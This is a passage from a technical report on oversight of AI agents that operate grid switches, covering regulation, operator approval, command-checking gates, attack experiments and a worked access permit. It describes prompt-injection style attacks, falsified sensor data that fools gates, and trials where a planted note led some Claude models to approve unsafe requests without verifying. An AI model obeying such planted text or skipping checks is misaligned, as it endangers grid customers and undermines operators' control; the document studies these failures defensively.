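A grid company can delay most of these duties by acting early. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Omnibus clarifies that a provider that has lawfully sold or put into service one unit of a system before the deadline can keep supplying the same type and model without new certification. This grace period ends when the system's design changes significantly.

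The exemption helps makers of stable equipment much more than makers of AI agents. A protection relay with a small learned component might stay the same for 10 years. A switching agent whose supplier replaces the underlying model in March 2028 would probably lose the exemption then, because the new model can change every decision the agent makes. To keep the exemption, a company might also postpone a useful correction, which would make the grid less safe.

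Article 60 of the AI Act is closer to a permit than the high-risk duties are. It lets a provider test an Annex III system in real conditions before it enters the market, outside the Act's special test programmes, called regulatory sandboxes. The provider needs a test plan and approval from a market surveillance authority. The test may last up to six months, with one extension of up to six more, and the provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Article 60 therefore provides an approving body and an end date, which the joint guidance lacks. The Act doesn't require an expiry date once the product is on the market, but a grid company could keep one by making the agent's access lapse unless somebody renews it.

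### The EU electricity cybersecurity code

The EU's electricity cybersecurity code, Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1366, protects cross-border electricity flows against cyber attacks. National authorities identify "high-impact" and "critical-impact" companies by how much an attack on them could disturb those flows. The companies must run a cybersecurity management system, assess their risks in a three-year cycle and apply minimum controls to their important systems. Critical-impact companies must apply stricter controls to the most important ones. The supplier rules cover suppliers' access to a company's equipment.

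The code applies whether or not a company uses AI. The company must assess and protect an agent with access to a critical system, much as it would under the CIP standards. The code may not cover a small distribution company, even if its agent operates hundreds of switches, because an error would not affect cross-border flows.

A company must report a qualifying cyber attack within four hours of learning that it is reportable. This deadline can apply if an intruder takes over an agent and opens breakers, but not if the agent opens them because it misread a measurement. Operators often cannot distinguish the two cases in the first few minutes, so treating an unexplained command as a possible attack also helps the company meet the deadline.

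### Whether human approval is too slow

Remedial action schemes act too fast for a person to approve each operation. An agent built on a large language model could not replace these schemes, because it may need several seconds to respond.

Most tasks that companies might give an agent are slower. The U.S. Department of Energy's evaluation suggests that feeder restoration keeps most of its reduction in customer outage minutes when an operator confirms each sequence. The German rules normally allow five minutes to respond to an overload, enough for an operator to look at one proposal.

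The stronger objection is that proposals can arrive faster than an operator can check them. If a storm causes 60 proposals in an hour and each takes two minutes to check, one operator will still have an hour of work left when that hour ends. Customers would wait longest when they most need the automation. A company could add staff before a forecast storm or let the agent carry out a few thoroughly studied actions alone. It could also have the agent combine related steps into one proposal, though the operator would then have more to check at once.

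### Whether approval becomes routine

There is good evidence that people check automated systems less carefully than they should. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid that was very reliable but occasionally missed an event. When the aid missed one, the students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without an aid. The gap is large, though the participants were students rather than certified grid operators and the task was artificial.

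Frequent prompts can make the problem worse. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviews studies in which doctors overrode 49% to 96% of the warnings from their prescribing software. Many of these overrides were justified because the warnings were irrelevant, but a person who dismisses irrelevant prompts all day may easily dismiss an important one.

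An agent that is usually right creates a similar problem. Suppose it makes 20 proposals a day, one in 1,000 is harmful, and five operators share the work equally. A harmful proposal arrives about every 50 days, and each operator sees one about every eight months, by which time they may have approved about 1,000 correct proposals in a row.

The case for requiring operator approval is that the operator may have information the agent lacks, such as a phone call from a crew or a report of smoke near a substation. CISA and its partners add that oversight helps detect errors and keeps staff trained for an emergency. They cite no measurements for this, and approving proposals maintains an operator's skill only if the operator has to think through the decision. Operators would keep more of that skill if they had to predict which feeder will pick up the load before seeing the agent's proposal than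 if they just clicked "approve".

Companies can measure whether operator approval still works as a safeguard. Airports insert images of fictional weapons into baggage scans to keep screeners alert and to test them. A grid company could similarly insert an occasional harmful proposal and set the gate to block it whatever the operator answers. If operators approve four in 10 of these proposals, approval is a weak safeguard and the company has to rely more on the gate. The company can also track response times, since an operator who approves most proposals within two seconds cannot have checked the network.

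Operator approval is most useful for commands that are infrequent, have serious consequences and leave at least a few minutes for a decision. Routine commands within studied limits can go through the gate without it, which leaves operators more time for the proposals that need them. A proposal that nobody answers in time should lapse, because treating silence as consent would let the agent act unchecked when the control room is busiest.

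## Experiments with checks between AI agents and grid commands

Operators may approve a harmful proposal out of habit, so a company that gives an AI agent write access depends heavily on the gate that checks the agent's commands. Researchers tested several gates in 2026. With most of them, a language model plans the work and explains the results, conventional engineering software does the calculations, and a verification step determines which results to pass on. Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) recommend this division of labour for the whole field in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*.

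Their reason is that a language model presents a wrong number as fluently as a correct one, so an operator cannot tell which it is without repeating the calculation. But good tools don't make the model competent. In a case study by Rojas and colleagues, an agent with such tools repaired only 17 of 39 simulated contingencies, which are cases where the grid has lost a line or other equipment.

### Four rules on a model of the Greek grid

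Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, built a control-room assistant on a network twin of the Greek transmission grid. A network twin is a computer model of the grid, fed with measurements, that predicts what a command would do. This one has 35 buses (the points where lines, generators and loads meet) and 46 lines. The language model can produce only two kinds of output: a request to run a tool or a final answer. Software outside the model processes both and enforces four rules:

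- The model can run only the nine tools on a fixed list, called a whitelist.
- One request from the operator can lead to at most five tool calls, the step budget.
- A tool with side effects runs only after the operator has approved it.
- Every number in the results comes from a tool's output or from the inputs to that tool, never from the model.

Under the third rule, when the model proposes using a tool with side effects, the software suspends the request and creates an approval token for one user, one session, one tool and one exact set of inputs. The operator has to confirm it in a separate prompt, and typing "yes" in the conversation does not count. The token expires after five minutes by default and works only once, even if two attempts to use it arrive together. It authorises a single action, unlike an access token on a substation device, which gives a client a role it can use repeatedly.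 If a company used the same design for switching, approval to open breaker 12 would not let the agent open breaker 13.

For the fourth rule, the software labels each result F1, F2 and so on. The model writes the label where the number should go, and the software fills in the value, unit and time. If the model writes a number itself, the software shows a standard summary instead of the answer.

The researchers wrote 118 tasks. Some were ordinary questions, some contained missing or malformed data, and 14 were attacks, such as false claims of authority, instructions hidden in equipment descriptions and attempts to reuse an old token. They ran every task three times on each of four language models with 12 to 35 billion parameters, small enough to run on one graphics card inside a company's own network. The four rules held in all 1,416 runs, and in a separate series of 590 runs with Mistral-Nemo,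 the smallest model. In that series, the model issued 15 requests for tools outside the whitelist, and the software blocked them all.

The researchers then removed the software and gave Mistral-Nemo the tools directly:

| Result for Mistral-Nemo | With the rules | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Approval-requiring runs that executed without authorisation | 0 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
| Runs that exceeded five tool calls | 0 of 354 | 8 of 354 |
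| Answers in which the evidence supported every number | 199 of 199 | 107 of 273 |
| Ordinary tasks completed correctly | 172 of 186 | 88 of 186 |

The result in the first row was almost inevitable. In 36 of the 45 runs, the operator had asked for the tool in the ordinary way, and without the software there was no approval step to wait for. The model did not bypass any controls. But the result does show that a company cannot expect a model to supply a missing approval step by itself.

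Controls were also switched off one at a time. Without the check on the form of requests, 18 of 36 malformed requests went through, and without the step budget, one run made 14 tool calls.

The tools that needed approval were a simulation of line outages and two forecasting jobs, none of which could move a breaker. Only 180 of the 1,416 runs involved an approval. With no failures in 180 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in 60 at 95% confidence. That estimate assumes the runs were independent, but they repeated the same 15 tasks.

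The study also did not test human judgement, because a program played the operator and approved the proposals. In three of the 590 runs, the model proposed to simulate the outage of one line when the operator had asked for two. The software correctly held these proposals for approval but could not detect the error, and a busy operator might have approved them.

The rule about numbers has the same weakness. In 11 of 310 ordinary runs, the model chose the wrong tool or inputs, for example by retrieving a generation forecast instead of a load forecast. In three of these runs, it simulated the neighbouring hour. All the numbers were genuine, but they were not the ones requested. If an agent planned a 6 p.m. transfer with the loads for 5 p.m., it could easily overestimate the receiving feeder's spare capacity. The software prints the source and time next to each number, so an operator who reads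 them can catch the error.

The checks took 12 to 16 milliseconds per request, while the language model took about 1.9 seconds. Speed is therefore no reason to leave out the checks, even for an agent that handles requests all day.

Mylonas and colleagues also replaced the language model with a simple program that chose tools by fixed rules. The program completed 77% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 92% for the language model, and failed every task that needed several steps. A company whose agent would do only one or two standard jobs may not need a language model.

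None of the four rules concerns what an approved action does to the grid. An agent could use a whitelisted tool, stay within its budget, quote real numbers and get approval, and still open a line that the rest of the network needs.

### A release rule that predicts the consequence

Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, tested a gate that calculates the consequence of each command before releasing it. The release rule is:

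G(x, a) = 1[a has a valid form] × 1[f(x, a) is in S]

Here x is the current state of the grid, a is the proposed command, f(x, a) is the state that the network twin predicts after the command, and S is the set of safe states. Each bracket equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 if not, so G equals 1 only if both are true. In a safe state, the network is not split into separate parts, every line and generator is within its limits, total disconnected load is within one limit, and disconnected load for critical customers is within a stricter one.

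Suppose three identical lines carry 240 MW from a power station to a city, 80 MW on each. Each line is rated at 135 MW. An agent proposes to open line 2.

1. The gate checks the form. Opening a line is a permitted type of command, line 2 exists and no field is missing, so the first bracket is 1.
2. The twin takes a copy of the current state, removes line 2 and recalculates the flows. The other two lines would carry 120 MW each.
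3. The gate compares the prediction with the limits. The city would still have a supply and 120 MW is below 135 MW, so the second bracket is 1.
4. The gate releases the command.

If the city were drawing 300 MW, the other two lines would have to carry 150 MW each. The second bracket would be 0, and the gate would block the same command even though the agent's access rights had not changed. It would then report which limit the command would violate and pass the decision to an operator or a separately certified controller.

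A company that combines this rule with approval tokens has to apply it both when the agent makes the proposal and when the operator uses the token, because the grid can change in five minutes. If line 1 tripped after the proposal, opening line 2 would leave line 3 carrying the full 240 MW.

The gate ignores the wording that led to a command, which is useful because text filters are easy to evade. When Rafy compared the gate with a filter that looked for suspicious phrases, the filter missed attacks that used disguised wording or a falsified procedure document.

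### The hash-chained log

The gate records every decision in a log that reveals later changes. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that changes completely if the text does. The code for record t is:

h(t) = H(h(t−1), r(t))

Each record contains a code for the state of the grid, the command, the decision and the reason. Each new code also depends on the previous one, so if someone changes record 50 from "blocked" to "released", its code and every later code no longer match. Rafy altered a decision in a test log, and the verification program detected the change.

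However, anyone who controls the whole log can change record 50 and then recalculate all the later codes. The company therefore has to copy the latest code regularly to a machine that this person cannot reach. A command that bypassed the gate leaves no record in the chain, so to find one, an investigator has to compare the log with the substations' own records.

### What 421 against 0 means

Rafy ran 1,000 trials on the IEEE 14-bus system, the small test network that State Grid's researchers also used for voltage control. Half of the trials simulated an attack. A random generator, not a language model, proposed the commands. Rafy set it to choose an unsafe command 84% of the time during attacks, and it produced 421 in the 500 attacked trials.

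| What decides whether to release a command | Unsafe releases in 500 attacked trials |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 421 |
| A check of the command's form | 421 |
| The text filter | 210 |
| The full release rule | 0 |

The 421 follows from the generator's setting, so it does not measure how often an attacker could manipulate a real agent. The zero is not evidence of safety either, because Rafy used the same network model, measurements and limits to decide which commands were unsafe and to run the gate. Barring a programming error, the gate's decisions had to match those classifications. As Rafy acknowledges, the trials verify only that the program follows its own rule.

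In a second, more informative experiment, Rafy left the gate's data unchanged but altered the loads or line ratings used to judge the outcome. The table gives the share of truly unsafe commands that the gate released.

| Size of the error | Loads wrong in either direction, by up to this much | Real line ratings lower than the gate's, by this much |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
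| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Wrong ratings do more damage than wrong loads because the rating errors are all in the same direction, while errors in individual loads partly cancel out. In the three-line example, if the real rating is 20% lower than the nominal one, each line can carry only 108 MW. The gate still releases the command at a load of 240 MW, and the two remaining lines are overloaded by 11%. A line's real rating can fall below its nominal rating on a hot day with little wind.

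A company can protect itself by setting the gate to assume lower line ratings. If the gate used 108 MW, it would block this command, but it would also block it on cool days when the lines could carry the load. Rafy leaves this choice to the company's operating policy.

The exact percentages do not apply to other networks. The 14-bus system has no suitable line ratings, so Rafy assigned each line 135% of its normal flow or 25 MW, whichever was higher. The calculation also uses DC power flow, a simplification that covers active power but not voltage. On many distribution feeders, voltage reaches its limit before the lines do, so a gate there needs a calculation that includes voltage. Rafy tested only single commands, not whether an agent could reach an unsafe state through several commands that each pass the check.

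On a small network, half of the gate's decisions took less than 0.18 milliseconds. A company would need to repeat that measurement on its own network, but the calculation is unlikely to delay an agent that takes seconds to make each proposal.

### When the agent and the gate share false data

*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) examines deliberately falsified data, whereas the errors in Rafy's study were not aimed at the gate. The agent and the gate normally rely on the same state estimate and network records. If these are wrong, the agent proposes a harmful command and the gate approves it for the same reason. A second copy of the measurements helps detect an agent's mistake, but it does not help if the measurements themselves are false.

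Xia simulated a feeder with 123 buses and 26 solar installations that can produce up to 8.13 MW. Solar power raises the voltage, so the operator sometimes limits how much the installations may feed in. In the experiment, groups of installations sent requests to produce more. A request was unsafe if granting it would push the voltage anywhere on the feeder more than 5% above its nominal value, for example above 126 volts on a 120-volt supply.

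Xia's experiment used two separate models, unlike Rafy's main experiment. One represented the real feeder and was used to determine whether a request was actually unsafe. The other represented what the operator knew, and the gate could use only that one. To make the test demanding, Xia placed all 1,654 requests close to the limit.

The simulated attacker controlled the data that the solar installations report, which often passes through a manufacturer's cloud service. The attacker falsified this data so that the voltage appeared lower than it was, and the results of the standard statistical tests for bad data changed little.

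### The independent-meter check

Xia's remedy is to read a few customers' smart meters, whose data reach the company by another route. The gate selects four meters where it expects the command to raise the voltage most and requires at each of them:

y + Δv ≤ Vmax + τ

Here y is the meter reading, Δv is the predicted rise, Vmax is the voltage limit and τ is a tolerance for measurement error, which was zero in the main tests. Suppose a request would raise the voltage at one house by 1.8 volts:

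| | With the falsified estimate | With the meter reading |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage before the command | 123.6 V | 124.9 V |
| Predicted rise | 1.8 V | 1.8 V |
| Voltage after the command | 125.4 V | 126.7 V |
| Limit | 126.0 V | 126.0 V |
| Decision | Approve | Reject |

The meter may be slightly wrong. If the true voltage at another house is 124.0 volts, the same rise takes it to 125.8 volts, which is safe. But if the meter reads 0.4 volts too high, the calculated result is 126.2 volts, and the gate rejects the request. With a tolerance of 0.3 volts, the gate would approve it, but it would also approve some requests that raise the true voltage slightly above the limit.

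The full version of the check adds a trial step, in which the gate first allows a quarter or half of the requested increase and compares the measured rise with the prediction. If the two differ too much, the network records are probably wrong, and the gate passes the request to an operator.

| Gate | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests rejected without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Network twin with standard bad-data tests | 95% | 3% |
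| The same, with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| The same, with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| The same, after asking the solar installations again | 94% | 3% |
| Independent meters and a trial step | 3.1% | 22% |

A safety margin works reasonably well against ordinary errors but poorly against an attacker who knows the margin and can allow for it. Asking the installations again is no better, because the attacker can repeat the false answer.

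Every safe request in the test would have brought the voltage within 1% of the limit, so the share of safe requests rejected would probably be much smaller than 22% on an ordinary day. Without the trial step, the meter check rejected 56% of the safe requests that would have brought the voltage within 0.25% of the limit, but only 1% of those that would have left it between 0.75% and 1% below. A wrong rejection here wastes some solar power, but it could do real harm if the command were needed to relieve an overload, so a company should not copy these settings for every type of command.

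The gate approved 32% of unsafe requests when Xia added the same four readings to the state estimate, compared with 8% when it checked the limit directly, at a similar rate of false rejections. The estimate combines the four correct readings with a large number of false ones, while the direct check lets a single meter block the command.

### Attacks adapted to the check

Xia then let the attacker adapt to each gate. At first, 87% of unsafe requests got through even the full version, because the gate calculated the predicted rise partly from data the attacker controlled. Xia closed this gap by calculating the rise from the limits the operator had set for the installations. Adapted attacks then got 20% of unsafe requests past the gate, compared with 78% when the readings went into the state estimate. The successful attacks mostly caused small violations. Of the requests that would have exceeded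 the limit by more than 0.5%, 1.7% got through.

One in five is still a high rate for a safety check, and the true rate could be higher because Xia's attacker could choose only from a prepared set of attacks. The jump from 3.1% to 87% is a reason to distrust any gate that its designer has tested only against attacks on older gates. A company should ask people who know how its gate works to try to defeat it, and trace the source of every input to the gate, including the inputs to its predictions.

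Errors in utility records led the checks to approve unsafe requests even without an attacker. Utilities are often unsure which of a feeder's three phases supplies a particular house. When the records listed a solar installation on the wrong phase, the twin with bad-data tests approved 42% of unsafe requests and Xia's full check approved 12%. The meters help less in this case because the gate uses the same faulty records to decide which phase a meter is on.

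The check also depends on the meters responding. Xia notes that readings on demand take minutes, which is acceptable for a solar installation waiting to increase its output but too slow for many switching operations. If the meters were as reliable as those on the mobile network in Schleswig-Holstein, all four would respond at once 59% of the time, assuming independent failures. In the remaining cases, a gate that fails closed, meaning it blocks commands when a check cannot be completed, would have to request the readings again or refuse the command.

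### Trials with Claude models

Until then, the requests in Xia's experiments had not come from a language model. For the next trials, Xia had three of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, decide on the requests. Each could consult the state estimate and the network twin, read up to 12 smart meters, try part of a request, and then approve, reduce, reject or escalate it. The models did not know about any gate.

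The models had the same false estimate as the ordinary gate, but they usually read the meters without being told to, found that the readings were higher than the estimate, and reduced, rejected or escalated the request. They caused no violation in 174 decisions on unsafe requests under attack, although Xia had expected the false estimate to make them fail as the gate had. A simple program that trusted the estimate approved every one of those requests.

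But the models could also skip the check. Xia repeated the attack with a note in the data, supposedly from the company that manages the solar installations, saying that verification was not required. Haiku then approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading 12 meters in the wrong places, and Opus approved none. AI agents in the AI Security Institute's tests had similarly treated an automated reply as permission.

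Writing the checking procedure into the models' instructions gave mixed results. When the records listed an installation on the wrong phase, violations fell from four to one for Haiku, but rose from one to four for Sonnet and from none to two for Opus, out of 23 unsafe requests each. These numbers are too small to show a real difference, but they suggest that a company should not rely on written instructions to replace a gate, particularly because the statistical tests in Xia's gate are hard to express in a prompt.

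Xia also applied the gate to the decisions the models had made without the procedure in their instructions. The gate removed seven of the eight violations and added none. The models were already cautious, allowing only 68% to 76% of the additional solar power in safe cases, compared with 96% for the trusting program behind the same gate. Adding the gate reduced the models' share by at most four percentage points.

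Trying part of a request can itself push the voltage over the limit, as it did slightly in seven of the 1,027 trials in which a model used this option. A tool that lets an agent run tests on live equipment is a form of write access, so the gate has to check it too.

### A mandatory check that did not reduce violations

In the last trials, Xia offered the gate to Haiku and Sonnet as a tool. The simulated grid carried out whatever the model decided when using the gate was voluntary, but when it was mandatory, the grid accepted an approval only with a token from the gate for the exact settings being approved. Xia also ran two simple programs for comparison, including one that never called the gate.

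| Who decides | Used the voluntary gate | Violations, voluntary | Violations, mandatory | Share of safe power released, voluntary and mandatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 93% of trials | 10 of 164 | 12 of 164 | 77% and 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | All trials | 11 of 164 | 14 of 164 | 81% and 79% |
| Program that never calls the gate | None | 72 of 164 | 0 of 164 | 97% and 0% |

Making the check mandatory did not reduce violations for either model, and the small increases are within the range of chance. Both models already used the gate almost every time. Nearly all the remaining violations were requests that the gate had wrongly approved, so requiring its use could not prevent them. Most of these wrong approvals happened because the records had an installation on the wrong phase.

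This is a good reason to spend money on accurate records and better meters, but a weak reason to make the gate voluntary. The program that never called the gate caused 72 violations when the gate was voluntary and none when it was mandatory. A company cannot be sure that its agent will behave like Haiku or Sonnet did in this test, especially after a supplier replaces the model or someone plants a persuasive instruction in the data. The mandatory check reduced the models' safe solar power by two to five percentage points, a small loss in return for protection against an agent that stops checking.

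The trials covered one family of models, and Xia designed all the tools. Although the attackers had adapted to the gates, they did not adapt to what the models checked. An attacker who knew which meters Haiku usually reads might do better.

### Simulations, related tests and a federal testbed

All three studies were simulations, and no commands went to a live grid. Mylonas and colleagues used real measurements from Greece, but their tools acted only on the twin. Each study examined a single network in a steady state, so the results can't show how a gate performs when voltages collapse or messages arrive late. No certified system operator took part in any of the studies.

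No independent replication appears to have been published. Xia's experiment comes closest, but it uses a different network twin, modelled on the one in *TwinGridShield* with a fuller calculation that includes voltage. Without bad-data tests, Xia's twin approved every unsafe request when the attacker controlled all the solar data. This supports Rafy's warning that the gate depends on accurate data. Mylonas and colleagues have released their program and tasks, so another grid company could run the same tests on its own network.

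In *GridAnchor*, Bahi and Masrur (2026) simulated a rural feeder on which one AI agent forecasts, another estimates the feeder's state and a third controls batteries and solar output. Their check compares the agents' messages with measurements and a physical model, and corrects unsafe commands instead of just blocking them. In one case, a unit or scaling error by the third agent would have raised the voltage to 6.7% above nominal, past the 5% limit, but the check kept it to 4.3%. With the check, no voltage left the permitted range on the test days, but there was little to improve, since voltages were out of range at only 0.07% of the points and times checked without protection. Simpler checks did nearly as well.

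The Bahi and Masrur check missed most old messages that were consistent with each other. Like Xia's false data, such messages can pass a check for consistency. A gate can catch some of them by rejecting measurements older than a set limit, if the time stamps are reliable.

*FLARE* (2026), a benchmark for restoring power on a simulated feeder, is closer to a switching agent's work. It gives language models incomplete or degraded observations and counts their unsafe proposals without applying them. Removing the models' simulator hardly changed the quality of their choices, while other changes to the interface made the smallest model perform much worse. Letting an agent consult a simulator therefore does not replace a gate that runs the simulation itself.

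Companies may soon be able to run such tests outside their own laboratories. The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) introduces Stormbreaker, a testbed for language models and AI agents in power systems and operational technology. The department's energy-security office, CESER, developed it with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory for utilities, grid operators and suppliers, among others. It extends Mjölnir, an earlier testbed meant to help utilities and suppliers assess the security and reliability of AI models. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Advances AI Cybersecurity for Critical Infrastructure* describes another project, STAISYS, in which Sandia National Laboratories will evaluate AI in simulated energy infrastructure.

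Stormbreaker supports two kinds of test. In the first, configuration transfer, users change one part of the system at a time, such as the instructions, the tools or the environment, and measure the effect. This suits a company whose supplier has just replaced the model, because the company can keep everything else the same. In the second, limit discovery, users make a scenario steadily harder until the model fails. A company could begin with one fault on a feeder, then add a second fault, missing measurements and an outdated network map, and record where the agent first proposes a harmful transfer. The Department of Energy announced the testbed in July 2026 without publishing any results.

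## A worked permit for an AI agent that moves load between feeders

The gates that Rafy and Xia tested check one command at a time. A utility also has to decide who grants an agent write access, how long the access lasts and how staff withdraw it. The following example uses an invented utility and illustrative numbers, which a real utility would have to replace with results from its own studies.

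The utility has 400 remote-controlled switches on its medium-voltage feeders and wants an AI agent to move load from heavily loaded feeders to their neighbours. The agent may use 12 of the switches, move at most 3 MW at a time and make at most four transfers an hour.

The 12 switches form six pairs, and each pair can move one section of line between two feeders. The section switch, normally closed, connects the section to its usual feeder, and the tie switch, normally open, can connect it to a neighbouring one. To move the section without interrupting supply, the tie switch has to close before the section switch opens. The agent requests each transfer with one command, chosen from a list of 12 that covers moving each section to the neighbouring feeder and back. If the gate approves the request, the sequencer, a conventional program in the control system, operates both switches.

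### Who applies, who reviews and who signs

Utilities already have strict rules on who may order switching. *Switching and Clearance Procedures* (2024), the manual of Snohomish County PUD, a public utility in Washington state, bars staff from operating a device without an order from the system operator, apart from a few exceptions such as battery storage. Normally, staff must request a load transfer 24 hours ahead, and a change to computer systems ten days ahead if it could cause an outage.

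An agent that reacts to the evening's load cannot give a day's notice. A utility with similar rules would have to amend them so that the permit counts as the system operator's order and the advance study of the 12 transfers replaces the day's notice. Installing or updating the agent would still require ten days' notice.

In the example, the manager of distribution operations applies for the permit, because that department will use the agent and answer for its commands. The AI supplier provides documents but cannot apply. The utility's review follows CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), a guide from five US departments and agencies. Zero trust means checking each access request by identity, context and risk, instead of trusting anything already inside the network. The guide recommends that a board review every change to operational technology. Engineers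 check whether the change will work, safety staff check whether it adds danger, operators check whether it disrupts service, and maintenance staff assess its long-term cost. Management then authorises the change, and staff make a full backup immediately before and after it.

The utility adds a line foreman and an engineer from another company to the board. The foreman knows where crews work when a switch moves, and the outside engineer has no stake in the project.

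Before the board meets, engineers study the transfers. Each section can be on its usual feeder or the neighbouring one, which gives 64 arrangements. The utility allows at most two sections away from their usual feeders at once, which leaves 22. Another 36 arrangements occur halfway through a transfer, when two feeders are tied together. A further 60, based on NERC's inadvertent-operation test for remedial action schemes, have a third pair of feeders tied together by mistake while two sections are already away. That makes 118 arrangements, or 590 cases for five load levels, which a power-flow program can easily calculate overnight. A switch opening by mistake would cut power to one section, so the utility leaves out any section that supplies a hospital.

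Two trials follow. In the advisory trial, the agent proposes transfers but cannot make them, and engineers assess each proposal. The trial ends after 600 proposals, about four months at five a day, and the agent passes only if none was harmful. Even then, the true rate of harmful proposals could be as high as one in 200 at 95% confidence, or one every 40 days, so the gate remains essential. In the second trial, the agent makes 60 transfers, five of each kind, and an operator approves each one. Four months cannot include both the summer and the winter peak, so the first permits apply only at load levels that the trials covered.

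The director of system operations then signs an approval that is valid for one model version and at most 12 months. Under it, the system operator on duty issues a permit for each shift and may narrow its limits but not widen them.

NERC's standards rarely cover ordinary neighbourhood feeders, so they would normally not require the utility to file anything. The utility nevertheless sends its state regulator a notice 30 days before the agent first acts alone. The notice contains the 12 transfers, the worst result of each study, the trial results and the procedure for withdrawing access. The utility also sends the regulator quarterly counts of transfers, blocked requests and revocations. Filing gives the regulator a chance to object before an accident, but it does not amount to independent approval.

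### The fields of the permit

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Holder | The agent's own account, on one named server |
| Responsible employee | Manager of distribution operations |
| Devices | Tie switches T1 to T6 and section switches S1 to S6 |
| Actions | The 12 listed transfers, with no scheduling for later |
| Size | At most 3 MW per transfer, and at most two sections away from their usual feeders |
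| Rate | At least 15 minutes between transfers |
| Grid conditions | Measurements less than 60 seconds old; receiving feeder at or below 85% of its rating after the transfer; no fault or storm warning; no tag or crew on either feeder |
| Model version | Checksums of the weights, instructions and tools |
| Interrupted transfer | Reverse it, unless the operator chooses otherwise |
| Early end | A switch moves without explanation, a confirmation fails or the gate blocks two requests within an hour |
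| Approver | The system operator on duty, by name |
| Expiry | 19:00, or earlier if another operator takes over the desk |

Like the hashes in Rafy's log, a file's checksum changes if anyone alters the file, so editing even one sentence of the agent's instructions invalidates this permit. The current CIP standards might not count new instructions as a change.

Snohomish's operators must try to contact employees known to be near equipment before operating it remotely, except in an emergency. The agent cannot be relied on to make that call, so the permit's condition about crews requires them to report to the control room when they arrive, and the gate blocks both feeders until they report leaving. This fails if a crew forgets to report, so crews also need tags and locks at the equipment.

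The storm condition makes the agent unavailable at times when moving load would be particularly useful. But the trials included no storms, and the utility's fixed restoration program can keep running without the agent.

CISA also recommends setting read and write permissions for individual data points in control devices. The utility therefore lets the sequencer's account write to only 12 switches. If the gate wrongly approved a transfer through any other switch, the control system would reject the command.

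### An identity for the agent

The permit is useful only if the utility can tell the agent from everyone else. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), consists largely of open questions about how organisations should do this. It asks how to apply least privilege when a company cannot fully predict what actions an agent will need, how to issue and revoke an agent's keys, and how to link its actions to the person who approved them. NIST plans to demonstrate how existing identity standards can apply to agents.

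Many existing standards could help. OAuth issues access tokens, SPIFFE gives running programs cryptographic identities, and SCIM creates and removes accounts across several systems. But Booth and colleagues propose trying them on office work, security analysis and software development, not on physical equipment. The hardest question about least privilege is which actions an agent will need, and the utility's engineers can predict them all because its agent has only 12 possible actions.

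*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the description of a conference talk (Galluzzo, 2026), reports that NIST received more than 600 formal responses to the draft. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which now calls the technology SI, for "Super Intelligence", announces a summary of the comments and invites more. A utility that wants to connect an agent soon will have to do so without finished NIST guidance.

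NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post based on the comments, advises more firmly that each agent should have its own identifier and credentials, linked to the person or system that operates it, and should not borrow a person's login. It also warns against bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. The utility therefore ties each credential to a private key stored in the agent server's hardware, so an intruder who copies the credential cannot use it from another computer.

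### Ten-minute credentials

The shift permit does not itself let the agent send a request. For that, the agent needs a credential from the utility's identity server, and each credential expires after ten minutes. The server issues or renews one only if all these checks pass:

- The shift permit is valid and the responsible operator is logged in.
- The checksums match the approved model, instructions and tools.
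- The gate is running and receiving current measurements.
- The switches have confirmed the previous transfer.

The agent asks for a credential only when it has a transfer to request. This is just-in-time privileged access, which means granting powerful rights only when a task needs them and removing them soon afterwards. Each credential lasts 10 minutes, so an agent that makes five transfers in a 12-hour shift has write access for about 50 minutes. If it renewed its credential throughout the shift, it would use 72 credentials and have write access for all 720 minutes. An intruder who took over the server between transfers would find no usable credential, but could still ask for one.

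According to CISA, companies often use just-in-time access to limit suppliers' remote connections to maintenance periods. CISA also warns that this access must still be granted promptly, because delays can endanger safety or drive staff to unofficial workarounds. For the same reason, the utility gives its operators, but not the agent, emergency accounts that work when the identity server is down. NIST notes that just-in-time access is still not universal, even in organisations that have adopted zero trust.

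A ten-minute credential is short by the standards of office systems. NIST's *Protecting Tokens and Assertions* (2025), a draft for federal agencies and cloud providers, generally recommends a maximum of one hour, and less for riskier resources. AARC's *Recommendations for Token Lifetimes*, written for research networks, suggests one hour by default and no less than 15 minutes. AARC bases that minimum on typical sessions at an online service, which doesn't apply to an agent that needs less than a minute for each transfer. The drawback of ten-minute credentials is that the agent stops working sooner if the identity server fails.

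NIST also advises against granting access just because a token is valid, without considering the circumstances. In the example, the credential identifies the agent, while the gate applies the limits on megawatts, crews and time between transfers.

### How many commands get through before access ends

Once a utility starts to withdraw an agent's access, the number of further commands the agent can send is its command rate multiplied by the revocation time, which is how long complete withdrawal takes. An agent that sends one command every two seconds, about the speed of the language models Mylonas and colleagues tested, can send 300 in ten minutes. With direct access to the 12 switches, it could operate each one 25 times while the utility waited for a credential to expire.

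If the gate enforces at least 15 minutes between transfers, at most one transfer can begin in those ten minutes. That transfer can move at most 3 MW, and engineers have already studied it.

| Revocation time | Commands at one every two seconds | Transfers with a 15-minute interval | Chance of a transfer, if the agent makes one every 15 minutes |
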